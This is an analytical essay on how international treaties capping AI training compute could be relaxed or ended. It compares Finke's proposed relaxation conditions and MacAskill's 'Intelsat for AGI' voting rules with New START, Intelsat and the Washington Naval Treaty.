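MIRI's proposed halt has no end date, and the draft's articles on revision and duration contain no test for lifting it. Finke's paper, published in July 2026, addresses how such limits should end. He observes that most people who propose limits on AI have worked on the limits themselves, although a government would want to know how they would end before it signed. He looked for a model in older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, but none contained a test for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions dealt mainly with states that want to leave early.

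Finke imagines a treaty in which the NATO states and China cap the compute that goes into training any one model. A few states stay outside the treaty, with much less but still significant ability to build frontier AI. No party can switch off another's chips. The parties must meet a test, called a relaxation condition, before the cap rises. Finke expects a series of gradual rises, which could eventually make the cap too high to limit anyone.

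### Four tests and seven conditions

He judges each possible condition by four tests. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. Preservation of sovereignty means a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind, because a government without one is more likely to break the agreement. Precedent means something similar has worked before.

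Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. A less worried government would probably put sovereignty first, so the parties might disagree about the tests before they discussed the conditions.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
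|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Terms set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are Finke's own qualitative judgements, and some look generous once one asks what a determined government would do with each condition.

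### How each side could game them

If the treaty has no relaxation condition, the cap ends only when every party consents. Any party that gains from the cap can keep it by refusing, without giving a reason. Parties that want to end it must then break it or weaken it, for instance by blocking the reductions in the cap needed to keep pace with better algorithms. Finke rates this option medium for accuracy, assuming that unanimous consent would reflect a real fall in risk, but consent could just as easily reflect a bargain over tariffs.

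A clause on extraordinary events lets a state that wants to leave decide whether the clause applies. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that arms control treaties often require a departing state to give its reasons but generally let it judge whether they are good enough. A great power that wanted the cap lifted could wait for a pretext, and its departure would probably end the cap for everyone. The other parties could refuse to recognise the departure. The United States and others have done this since North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

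A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but Finke thinks the parties might have to extend the treaty's limits to cover developers' preparations for the expiry, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. A party that wanted to keep the cap would have to persuade the others before the deadline, and they could demand concessions in return for their votes.

A condition requiring the absence of AI incidents would never be met, because the AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 in 2025. The parties would need to set a threshold of severity and choose someone to decide which incidents crossed it. Developers who wanted the cap lifted could leave incidents unreported or blame the user. Finke points out that a party that wanted to keep the cap could arrange an incident. This might not attract much suspicion, since the database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents to malicious actors. He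 also concedes that it can be unclear whether harm came from an AI system or from its user, owner or manufacturer, which is hard to reconcile with a high grade for verifiability. Even an accurate record would be weak evidence, because smaller models could behave well for years without revealing how larger ones would behave.

Another condition for relaxing the limits is the creation of a global AI project, which would replace competing companies with one international developer. Everyone else would stay under the original limits. A party that wanted the limits relaxed quickly could try to meet the condition by founding a project with little more than a headquarters. If the condition named certain parties as required members, any of them could keep the limits in place by declining to join. The project would also risk entrenching its members, since they would control the only organisation allowed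 to train the largest models and would have a reason to keep judging everyone else unready.

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for AI, is the only condition that Finke rates as high in accuracy. One version relies on a council of experts, which governments could influence by choosing its members or the question it answers. He suggests asking the council how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. His rule, as printed, would end the agreement if the agreement was making catastrophe substantially less likely. He surely meant the opposite, but the same mistake in a treaty would be hard to correct once somebody benefited from it.

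The other version requires researchers to solve specified problems, such as proving mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or explaining all of a model's outputs in concepts people can understand. Finke also considers requiring that a model withstand attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported about 3,000 hours of such attempts on a protected model, in which no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a public challenge that followed, several people got harmful answers to every question within five days. Governments would therefore ask for the first kind of test if they wanted the cap lifted, and for a public challenge if they wanted it kept.

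The last option is to set the terms later. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, in which states committed mainly to research and left binding cuts to a later protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, he would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The delay would let the parties learn how safety research fares under the cap. *Stable Agreements*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the prospect of radical change is a reason to make agreements early but also makes it hard to know what they should contain. Parties can't fake a test that hasn't been set, but they can refuse to agree to one, and the outcome would then depend on what the treaty provides for when talks fail.

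### Five years, and then what

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would decide whether to accept these conditions. If they couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

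That doesn't cover the case where the parties can't agree on an extension either. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, the natural reading is that the cap would then lapse. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 parties, and if an extension needed all of them to agree, Iceland alone could end the cap by refusing. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. This would keep Iceland from blocking an extension, but the United States or China still could, since both would have to be in the group.

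The default also affects the terms of any new deal. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and a cautious state wants to raise it to 200 while an impatient state wants 1,000. If the cap lapses without a deal, the impatient state can insist on 1,000, because the cautious state prefers that to no limit. If the cap continues without a deal, the cautious state can insist on 200, because the impatient state prefers that to 100. Each state's preferences are the same in both cases, but the new cap is five times higher when the old one lapses automatically.

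A cap that ends automatically favours whoever can expand training fastest once it lapses. At present that is probably the United States, which has the most AI chips. Automatic continuation favours states that are content with their position under the cap. These would include countries with no frontier developers, which gain protection and give up little, and perhaps China, if better algorithms had let it catch up in the meantime. However, a government that distrusts the idea of a cap is more likely to sign one that ends automatically, and some governments may accept only a five-year cap.

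The recommendation also makes a gradual process sudden if talks fail. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, each operation will achieve 243 times as much after five years. A model then trained with 100 times the old cap would be equivalent to one trained on signing day with 24,300 times the cap. The cap itself might slow that progress, so the figure could be much lower, but the jump would still be large and several developers might make it at once. A small scheduled rise each year might be a better default, because neither side could then get the outcome it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

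### How New START ran out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended because of an expiry date much like the one Finke proposes. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the treaty would expire in February 2021 unless both parties agreed to extend it, for no more than five years. They extended it on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline and two weeks after a new president took office in Washington. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, this was the only extension the treaty allowed.

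In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States accused Russia of breaking the inspection rules, though never of exceeding the limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that on 22 September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

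American officials had reasons for letting the treaty expire. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying that an extension would not have been beneficial even if legally possible. He objected that the treaty bound only one other nuclear power, while China was building up without limits and Russia had tactical weapons it did not cover. But China had little reason to join. It has just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and its foreign ministry called the request to join "neither fair nor reasonable".

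The expiry date made it much easier for the United States to leave the treaty, because it could let the treaty expire by not answering an offer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that a party could use the withdrawal clause only if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The deadline did not produce a new agreement either. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were not in dialogue. In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and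 announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

An AI cap could end more abruptly than New START did. TASS notes that New START did not count warheads in storage that either side could deploy fairly quickly. A cap on training runs has a similar gap, because developers could build data centres for running existing models and switch them to training once the cap ends. Extra warheads add little to an arsenal that can already destroy the other side, so neither country had to rush when the treaty expired in February 2026. A much larger training run might matter a great deal, and anyone who expected a rival to start one would want to start first.

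### Whether four months' notice is enough

Under Finke's recommendation, a party could also leave before the five years were up by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. He bases the four months on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. According to the research group Epoch AI, his source for building times, the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months, and the fastest completed so far took about four. A party that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the cap by the time the centre could open.

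The calculation depends on that party reacting immediately. If its intelligence services took two months to find the site and its government took another month to decide, the cap would still bind it for three months after the centre opened. The outsider would also need time to train a model, which gives the parties some extra time. The scenario still sets an upper limit on the notice period, but it doesn't show that four months would be long enough for the parties left behind.

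Those parties need protection from a sudden exit, but other treaties are a less helpful guide to the notice period than they appear. Finke reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so nearly three quarters of them require longer. According to Helfer, Koremenos and Nau took a random sample of 142 treaties, mostly between two states, and found exit clauses in 60 per cent, or about 86. The most common notice periods were 12 and six months. More than half of the security agreements had no exit clause.

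Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer when a treaty has an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. A compute cap has this problem, and in Finke's setting nobody can use force to stop a party from cheating. Their results therefore point towards a longer notice period than usual, but Finke recommends a shorter one.

A short notice period also makes it easy to threaten to leave. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed their members to change course, and later rejoined. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then took the notice back before the period ended. A great power under an AI treaty could likewise threaten to leave whenever it wanted a higher cap, and the other members would have four months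 to decide how much to concede.

An escape clause would suit the scenario better. It lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. Helfer reports that governments used one 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to restrict imports under the main world trade agreement. An AI treaty could let the cap rise for all parties while an outsider was close to exceeding it, then restore the old cap once the threat had passed. Because this would deal with the emergency quickly, the ordinary notice period could be 12 months. Someone would have to certify that the outsider was a real threat, and governments could dispute that too, but the treaty would remain in place.

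### A halt that continues and a treaty that pauses models one by one

Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default from Finke's. Their halt continues until the two governments on its council agree to change it. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it could well be too short, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They argue that it's better to prepare for a long halt, since leaders can shorten it later. But both governments would have to agree to shorten it, and one that had come to favor the halt, perhaps because it froze a rival's progress, could veto the change.

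The suggested conditions for lifting the halt are demanding. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving AI control problems and a consensus that their methods work. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. If all of these were required, anyone who wanted the halt to continue would need to obstruct only one. The global project would be easy to obstruct, because a great power could simply stay out of it. But the conditions would guide the council without binding it, so two governments that wanted to lift the halt early could do so even if none of the conditions had been met.

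*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty with no end date and no single point at which limits are relaxed. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers need close oversight. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would choose the threshold and revise it. They would also examine each large model at intervals during its development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that work on that model stopped. A developer with a safe model could carry on without waiting for 33 governments to agree that AI in general had become safe.

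Proposed thresholds for training compute range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and nearly everyone expects to revise them as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold they propose, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. Experts at the institutes could probably keep up with that pace more easily than diplomats.

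Testing is the weak point of these proposals. Britain's institute has warned that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The tests that require the closest access to a model may also have to take place in its home country to protect secrets. American and Chinese institutes would then each examine their own country's models, and each government would have to trust its rival's results. An institute under political pressure could pass a national champion's model, or find fault with a foreign one that threatened to overtake it.

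The treaty also needs a rule for models that nobody can confidently call safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that work stops until the developer proves this. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that work continues until then. Because evaluations are immature, the institutes would be unable to reach either conclusion about many frontier models.

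## Intelsat's temporary terms and the plan to copy them for advanced AI

One way to get a quick agreement on unequal terms is to call them temporary and promise to renegotiate. The United States did this in 1964, when it and its allies founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends the same approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford. In January 2026 MacAskill followed it with a draft treaty. He would have a group of states build AGI together and stop others from building it separately, whereas MIRI and Finke would hold AI development back.

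### American control, for the time being

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success. His officials also worried that the telephone company AT&T would build its own system and serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries. The American government then negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks outside the United Nations, where the Soviet Union could delay them and developing countries would probably want one vote each.

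Article V of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. Negotiators set the quotas from forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. The minimum came from a rule that newcomers could together hold at most 17 per cent, which existing members would give up in proportion to their own shares.

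Those two figures are slightly inconsistent. Reducing 60.1 per cent by 17 per cent gives 49.9 per cent, just short of a majority. A floor of 50.5 per cent would require a starting share of nearly 61 per cent.

The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. The United States had to find those 12.5 points among its partners, and its partners could pass nothing without it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. But for many decisions about the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, so European members could delay those decisions but not block them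 permanently. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

COMSAT also managed the system under the committee's direction, which meant that an American company placed the contracts.

### What Europe got in return

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They bargained as a bloc and accepted the American terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Article IX required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

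Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so Europe stood to gain from waiting. The American negotiators knew this and tried to make the temporary period as long as possible. According to Forethought, they cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of satellites that stay over one point on the equator. These satellites needed simpler ground stations than the lower ones AT&T favoured, so they suited developing countries, where the United States wanted influence.

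The promise was weaker than it looked, because Article XV kept the temporary terms in force, with no expiry date, until permanent ones replaced them. The United States could therefore have kept its majority by attending the conference and agreeing to nothing. The agreement also did not specify how many parties had to accept the new terms. A dissatisfied member's main remedy was to leave, which took three months' notice.

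### Twenty-seven months of talks

The United States conceded less than it appeared to in its opening offer of October 1967. It proposed, according to the U.S. government's *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, that no member should have more than 50 per cent of the votes and that every substantive decision should need two thirds of them. The United States could no longer have passed decisions alone, but any member with more than a third of the votes could still have blocked them.

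A year later, the U.S. government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal papers from October and November 1968, called a permanent veto "not obtainable" because the Europeans, and probably others, would object too strongly. The papers advised against giving up the veto for nothing and suggested asking that COMSAT remain manager for a fixed number of years in return.

They also recommended giving each country one vote at the conference, since a request for weighted voting would look like an attempt to dominate. A state with more than half the votes inside Intelsat would then have one vote among more than 60 when the members rewrote its rules. The officials also saw that, because the 1964 agreement had no rule for how new terms would take effect, a member that objected at every stage could argue that the result did not bind it. Their remedy was a large majority and an offer to buy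 out any member that refused to join.

The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, described them in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The delegation's first chairman, Leonard Marks, had expected to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia produced the main compromise in 1970, and governments settled the text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date, and the United States kept its majority throughout.

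### The permanent terms

Article IX of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited any one governor on the board to 40 per cent of the votes, however much that governor's country used the satellites. The other governors shared the excess equally. Below the limit, votes depended on use of the system, and Intelsat recalculated the shares as use changed. A country whose traffic grew could therefore gain votes without a treaty amendment.

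The agreement also let the board overrule its largest member. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. If the United States, with 40 per cent of the votes, opposed a proposal on a board of 20, it could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but the other governors could still pass the proposal unless at least three of them also opposed it.

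Amendments followed the same pattern. The Assembly, where each state had one vote, first had to approve an amendment by a two-thirds majority. The amendment then took effect once two thirds of the states had accepted it, if they held two thirds of the investment shares, or once 85 per cent had, whatever their shares. It bound every member, including those that had refused it, so the United States no longer had a veto over the treaty's text.

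COMSAT lost its permanent role as manager but received a contract for another six years, which was close to the trade the 1968 papers had suggested. Intelsat's own staff took over fully in 1979.

The last big argument was about separate regional systems. The United States wanted one global system, while France and others wanted the option of a European one. Under Article XIV, states planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly. The Assembly would judge whether the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but it could only make a recommendation. Washburn recalled a long debate over punishing states that ignored the Assembly, which ended with no sanctions.

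### Why the United States kept its promise

By the time the talks began, the United States had made the early decisions it cared about. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought therefore describes the United States as having traded some later influence for speed and control at the start.

The United States also expected its share of the vote to fall even without a cap, so the cap was less of a loss. According to the COMSAT History Project, COMSAT's managers thought that American use of the satellites, to which votes would be tied, would keep growing but more slowly than everyone else's.

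The United States also needed the other members. A global system required ground stations in other countries, and governments allotted radio frequencies in a body where each had one vote. Intelsat's membership grew from 69 to 79 during the negotiations. The Soviet Union was preparing a rival, Intersputnik, which would probably have become more attractive if the United States had broken its promise.

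The United States gave up less by its concession on regional systems because it could refuse to launch them. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo, noted that nobody could set up a regional system without launch services, and recommended refusing to launch any that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to COMSAT's president in early 1971, set out a softer version. The United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite if two thirds of the Assembly approved it, but would make no advance promise otherwise. Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of such a majority against American opposition. The Assembly's advice did not bind Europe, but if Europe ignored it, the United States might refuse to launch its satellite.

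Johnson also had a reason to be generous. President Richard Nixon wanted European money for the space programme that would follow Apollo, and the State Department hoped Europe would give up developing its own launcher. Europe built one anyway, the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

Most of this evidence comes from American officials, and Washburn was describing his own success 14 years later. He called the change an evolution that COMSAT's managers had recognised as inevitable, though he also remembered COMSAT's chairman taking it as something like a personal defeat. But the internal papers of 1968 support the main point, because they show that officials decided before the conference began that the veto was not worth fighting for. The promise of 1964 ensured that everyone would negotiate by a certain date, but the outcome depended much more on the United States' need for partners and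 its declining lead.

The lack of sanctions later helped the United States, which had earlier opposed separate systems. By 1985 American regulators had approved private satellite systems outside Intelsat, and Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead with them even if the Assembly objected.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's plan and, in an appendix, a draft treaty in plain English. The organisation, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China could join later.

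The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Countries outside the project could remain "in good standing" by respecting the same limit and not attacking members. These countries would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

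Votes depend on equity, as they depended on quotas in 1964. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes.

MacAskill admits that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". He thinks the United States would refuse anything much less favourable, and that other countries would have even less say if it built AGI alone. He presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. Forethought notes in another copy that he has become more hesitant about such a project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve the problem of making AI do what people intend.

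### Who could amend the treaty

Under the draft treaty, an amendment needs two thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 per cent, so it can block any amendment.

Shares owned by companies carry no vote, so whether the United States can amend the treaty alone depends on how many shares companies buy. If they buy none, it needs another 14.7 percentage points, which it could just reach with the support of all eight other founders, who together hold 15. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share of those would be 52/77, or about 67.5 per cent, which is enough to amend the treaty alone.

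More generally, if *n* points of equity carry no vote, the American share of the vote is 52/(100 − *n*), which reaches two thirds when *n* is 22. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing could supply some of those 22 points, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of those countries would not be members.

| Shares without a vote | Points left to vote | US share of the vote | Can the US amend alone? |
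|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Those 10, plus 12 bought by companies | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, just |
| All 23 points for sale, bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both groups in full | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The problem could exist from the first day, because the 23 points go on sale in stages and unsold shares cannot vote. If the treaty counts only owned shares, the United States starts above two thirds even if the good-standing shares vote. It falls below two thirds only after other countries have bought more than one point.

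MacAskill's main text has a rule that would prevent this. Major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. But the draft treaty, the only version that lists amendments as major decisions, omits this rule. The main text's examples of major decisions are the AI's goals, deployment and the release of models. The other founders are protected only if negotiators combine the two versions, which MacAskill probably intended.

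Some important changes wouldn't need an amendment. The draft lets the organisation change the 10^27 threshold as algorithms improve, and doesn't list this as a major decision. On a literal reading, a simple majority is enough, so the United States could raise or lower the limit on everyone else's training whenever it liked. It could also approve an American company's training run above the limit, though the company would have to accept checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

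These rules resemble Intelsat's 1964 terms much more than its 1973 terms. The plan has no 40 per cent limit and no way for 85 per cent of the members to overrule the largest. Its shares also don't depend on use, so if Japan came to use the project's models more than anyone else, it could gain votes only by buying whatever equity was still for sale.

### Renegotiating with a state that already has AGI

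The draft treaty is officially temporary. The parties must agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. The draft doesn't specify who would choose the committee. If that is an ordinary decision, the American majority could choose the people who decide when the five-year period begins.

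The draft also has no provision for talks that fail. If the temporary terms then continue, the United States keeps its 52 per cent. If they lapse, the ban on training outside the project lapses too, and half of the project's computing power is on American soil. The United States would be comfortable either way, so it would have little reason to concede much. If permanent terms count as an amendment, it could also write them alone in three of the five cases in the table.

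Better drafting could fix those gaps, but the timing is harder to fix. Europe could accept a delay in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, whereas AGI might make it grow. Forethought's history notes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is increasing. Forethought's plan nevertheless puts the deadline up to five years after AGI. In one of the plan's scenarios, American leaders expect an economy that doubles every year. After five years, that economy would be 32 times its original size, while one growing at 3 per cent a year would be only 16 per cent larger. Sharing the project's profits among members would narrow the gap, but the United States would receive the largest share.

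The partners' leverage would also fall. The United States depends on ASML's chip-making machines and on foreign researchers. Withholding those machines or selling them to China are among the threats that, under the plan, could bring the United States into the project. Such threats are strongest before AGI exists. Once the United States had enough chips, and AI that could do the researchers' work and help design new factories, it might no longer need its partners. A promise made in the 2020s would do little to solve this commitment problem, which is the same one as in the bargaining example.

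In reply, MacAskill proposes giving the partners physical control as well as legal rights. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require two thirds of the founders. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is a point on a straight line, and each of several people gets a different point on the same line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. With a more complicated curve, finding the secret can require six people out of nine.

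Together these measures would make a sudden American takeover much harder. If American troops seized a data centre, the other founders could switch it off, and the stored models would be useless without at least five of those founders.

The protection looks weaker over five years. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy the model while it runs. Engineers could disconnect the switches at American sites. The United States could also retrain a model, since the companies MacAskill suggests as contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have most of their staff and expertise in the country. The partners would have to act early, on uncertain evidence, and they would lose their own access to AGI if they shut down the project.

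The switches may also be too powerful for the United States to accept. If any founder could use them alone, New Zealand could threaten to stop the whole project during an unrelated dispute. Forethought's notes concede that the United States might refuse, and offer a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the other founders owned half the chips and destroyed all of theirs, the United States would still have the other half. A training run that had taken three months would then take about six, which would do little to deter a state that expects to dominate the world afterwards.

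The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the division of the models. If a separate agreement created them, its amendment rule would matter as much as the treaty's, because a United States with two thirds of the votes must not be able to remove them by vote.

The promise is more believable if AGI changes the balance of power slowly. MacAskill now thinks it more likely than he once did that AI that improves its own software will speed up progress only modestly. In that case, the United States would still need foreign chips, customers and researchers when the talks began, much as it needed ground stations in 1969.

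To guard against the faster case, negotiators could schedule the talks before AGI, for instance when the project first trains a model above an agreed size. The original treaty could also lower the American share at that point unless two thirds of the founders voted to postpone the change. The partners would then bargain while their chips and machines still mattered. But the United States would give up the years of control that are the plan's main attraction for it, and might decide to build AGI alone.

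## The Washington Naval Treaty and fixed ratios between powers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allotted each party a fixed tonnage of warships, and therefore a fixed rank, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI treaty that would allot each state a quantity of chips. Japan accepted a smaller navy than its main rivals without any promise of a larger share later, unlike Europe, which accepted a minority of the votes in Intelsat because it expected to get more. In 1934 Japan gave the notice that ended the treaty for everyone.

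### What each side gave up in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes a Japanese plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and an American plan for a navy "second to none". Few politicians wanted to pay for such fleets. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the head of Japan's navy, was certain Japan would lose a building race against the United States.

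The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by naming the ships that he wanted the three countries to scrap. Five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. The text in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) contains these limits:

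| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, but the treaty's own figures work out to 1.67 for France and Italy. The 1.75 fits the rounder totals of 500,000 and 300,000 tons that *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives for the larger navies.

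No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed not to start building any for ten years. Maurer and Maurer count 66 capital ships that the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled. The treaty lists 68, plus eight Japanese ships not yet begun. Thirteen of the 28 American ships listed were still under construction, so the United States gave up ships that would have extended its lead.

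The fleets were to reach the agreed ratio slowly. The replacement tables ran to 1942, when the United States and Britain would have 15 capital ships each and Japan nine. In the meantime, the United States had 18 and Japan had ten.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners reckoned that an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as large as the defending one. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large. To attack Japan, though, the American fleet would have to cross the Pacific, and it would arrive weaker if it had no good bases on the way. At the 60 per cent ratio, losing a tenth of its strength would reduce its advantage to 1.5.

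This is why Kato asked for a freeze on fortifications. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record, quotes the minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921 at which Kato asked how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. He proposed that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified in return. Hughes agreed, except on Hawaii. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he expected Congress to refuse the money for stronger bases anyway.

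Article XIX bound the United States, Britain and Japan to maintain the "status quo" in named Pacific territories. They could replace worn-out equipment but could not build new bases or strengthen coastal defences. The minutes show that Japan, which had the smallest navy of the three, asked for this restriction, although Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed the limits on the Pacific.

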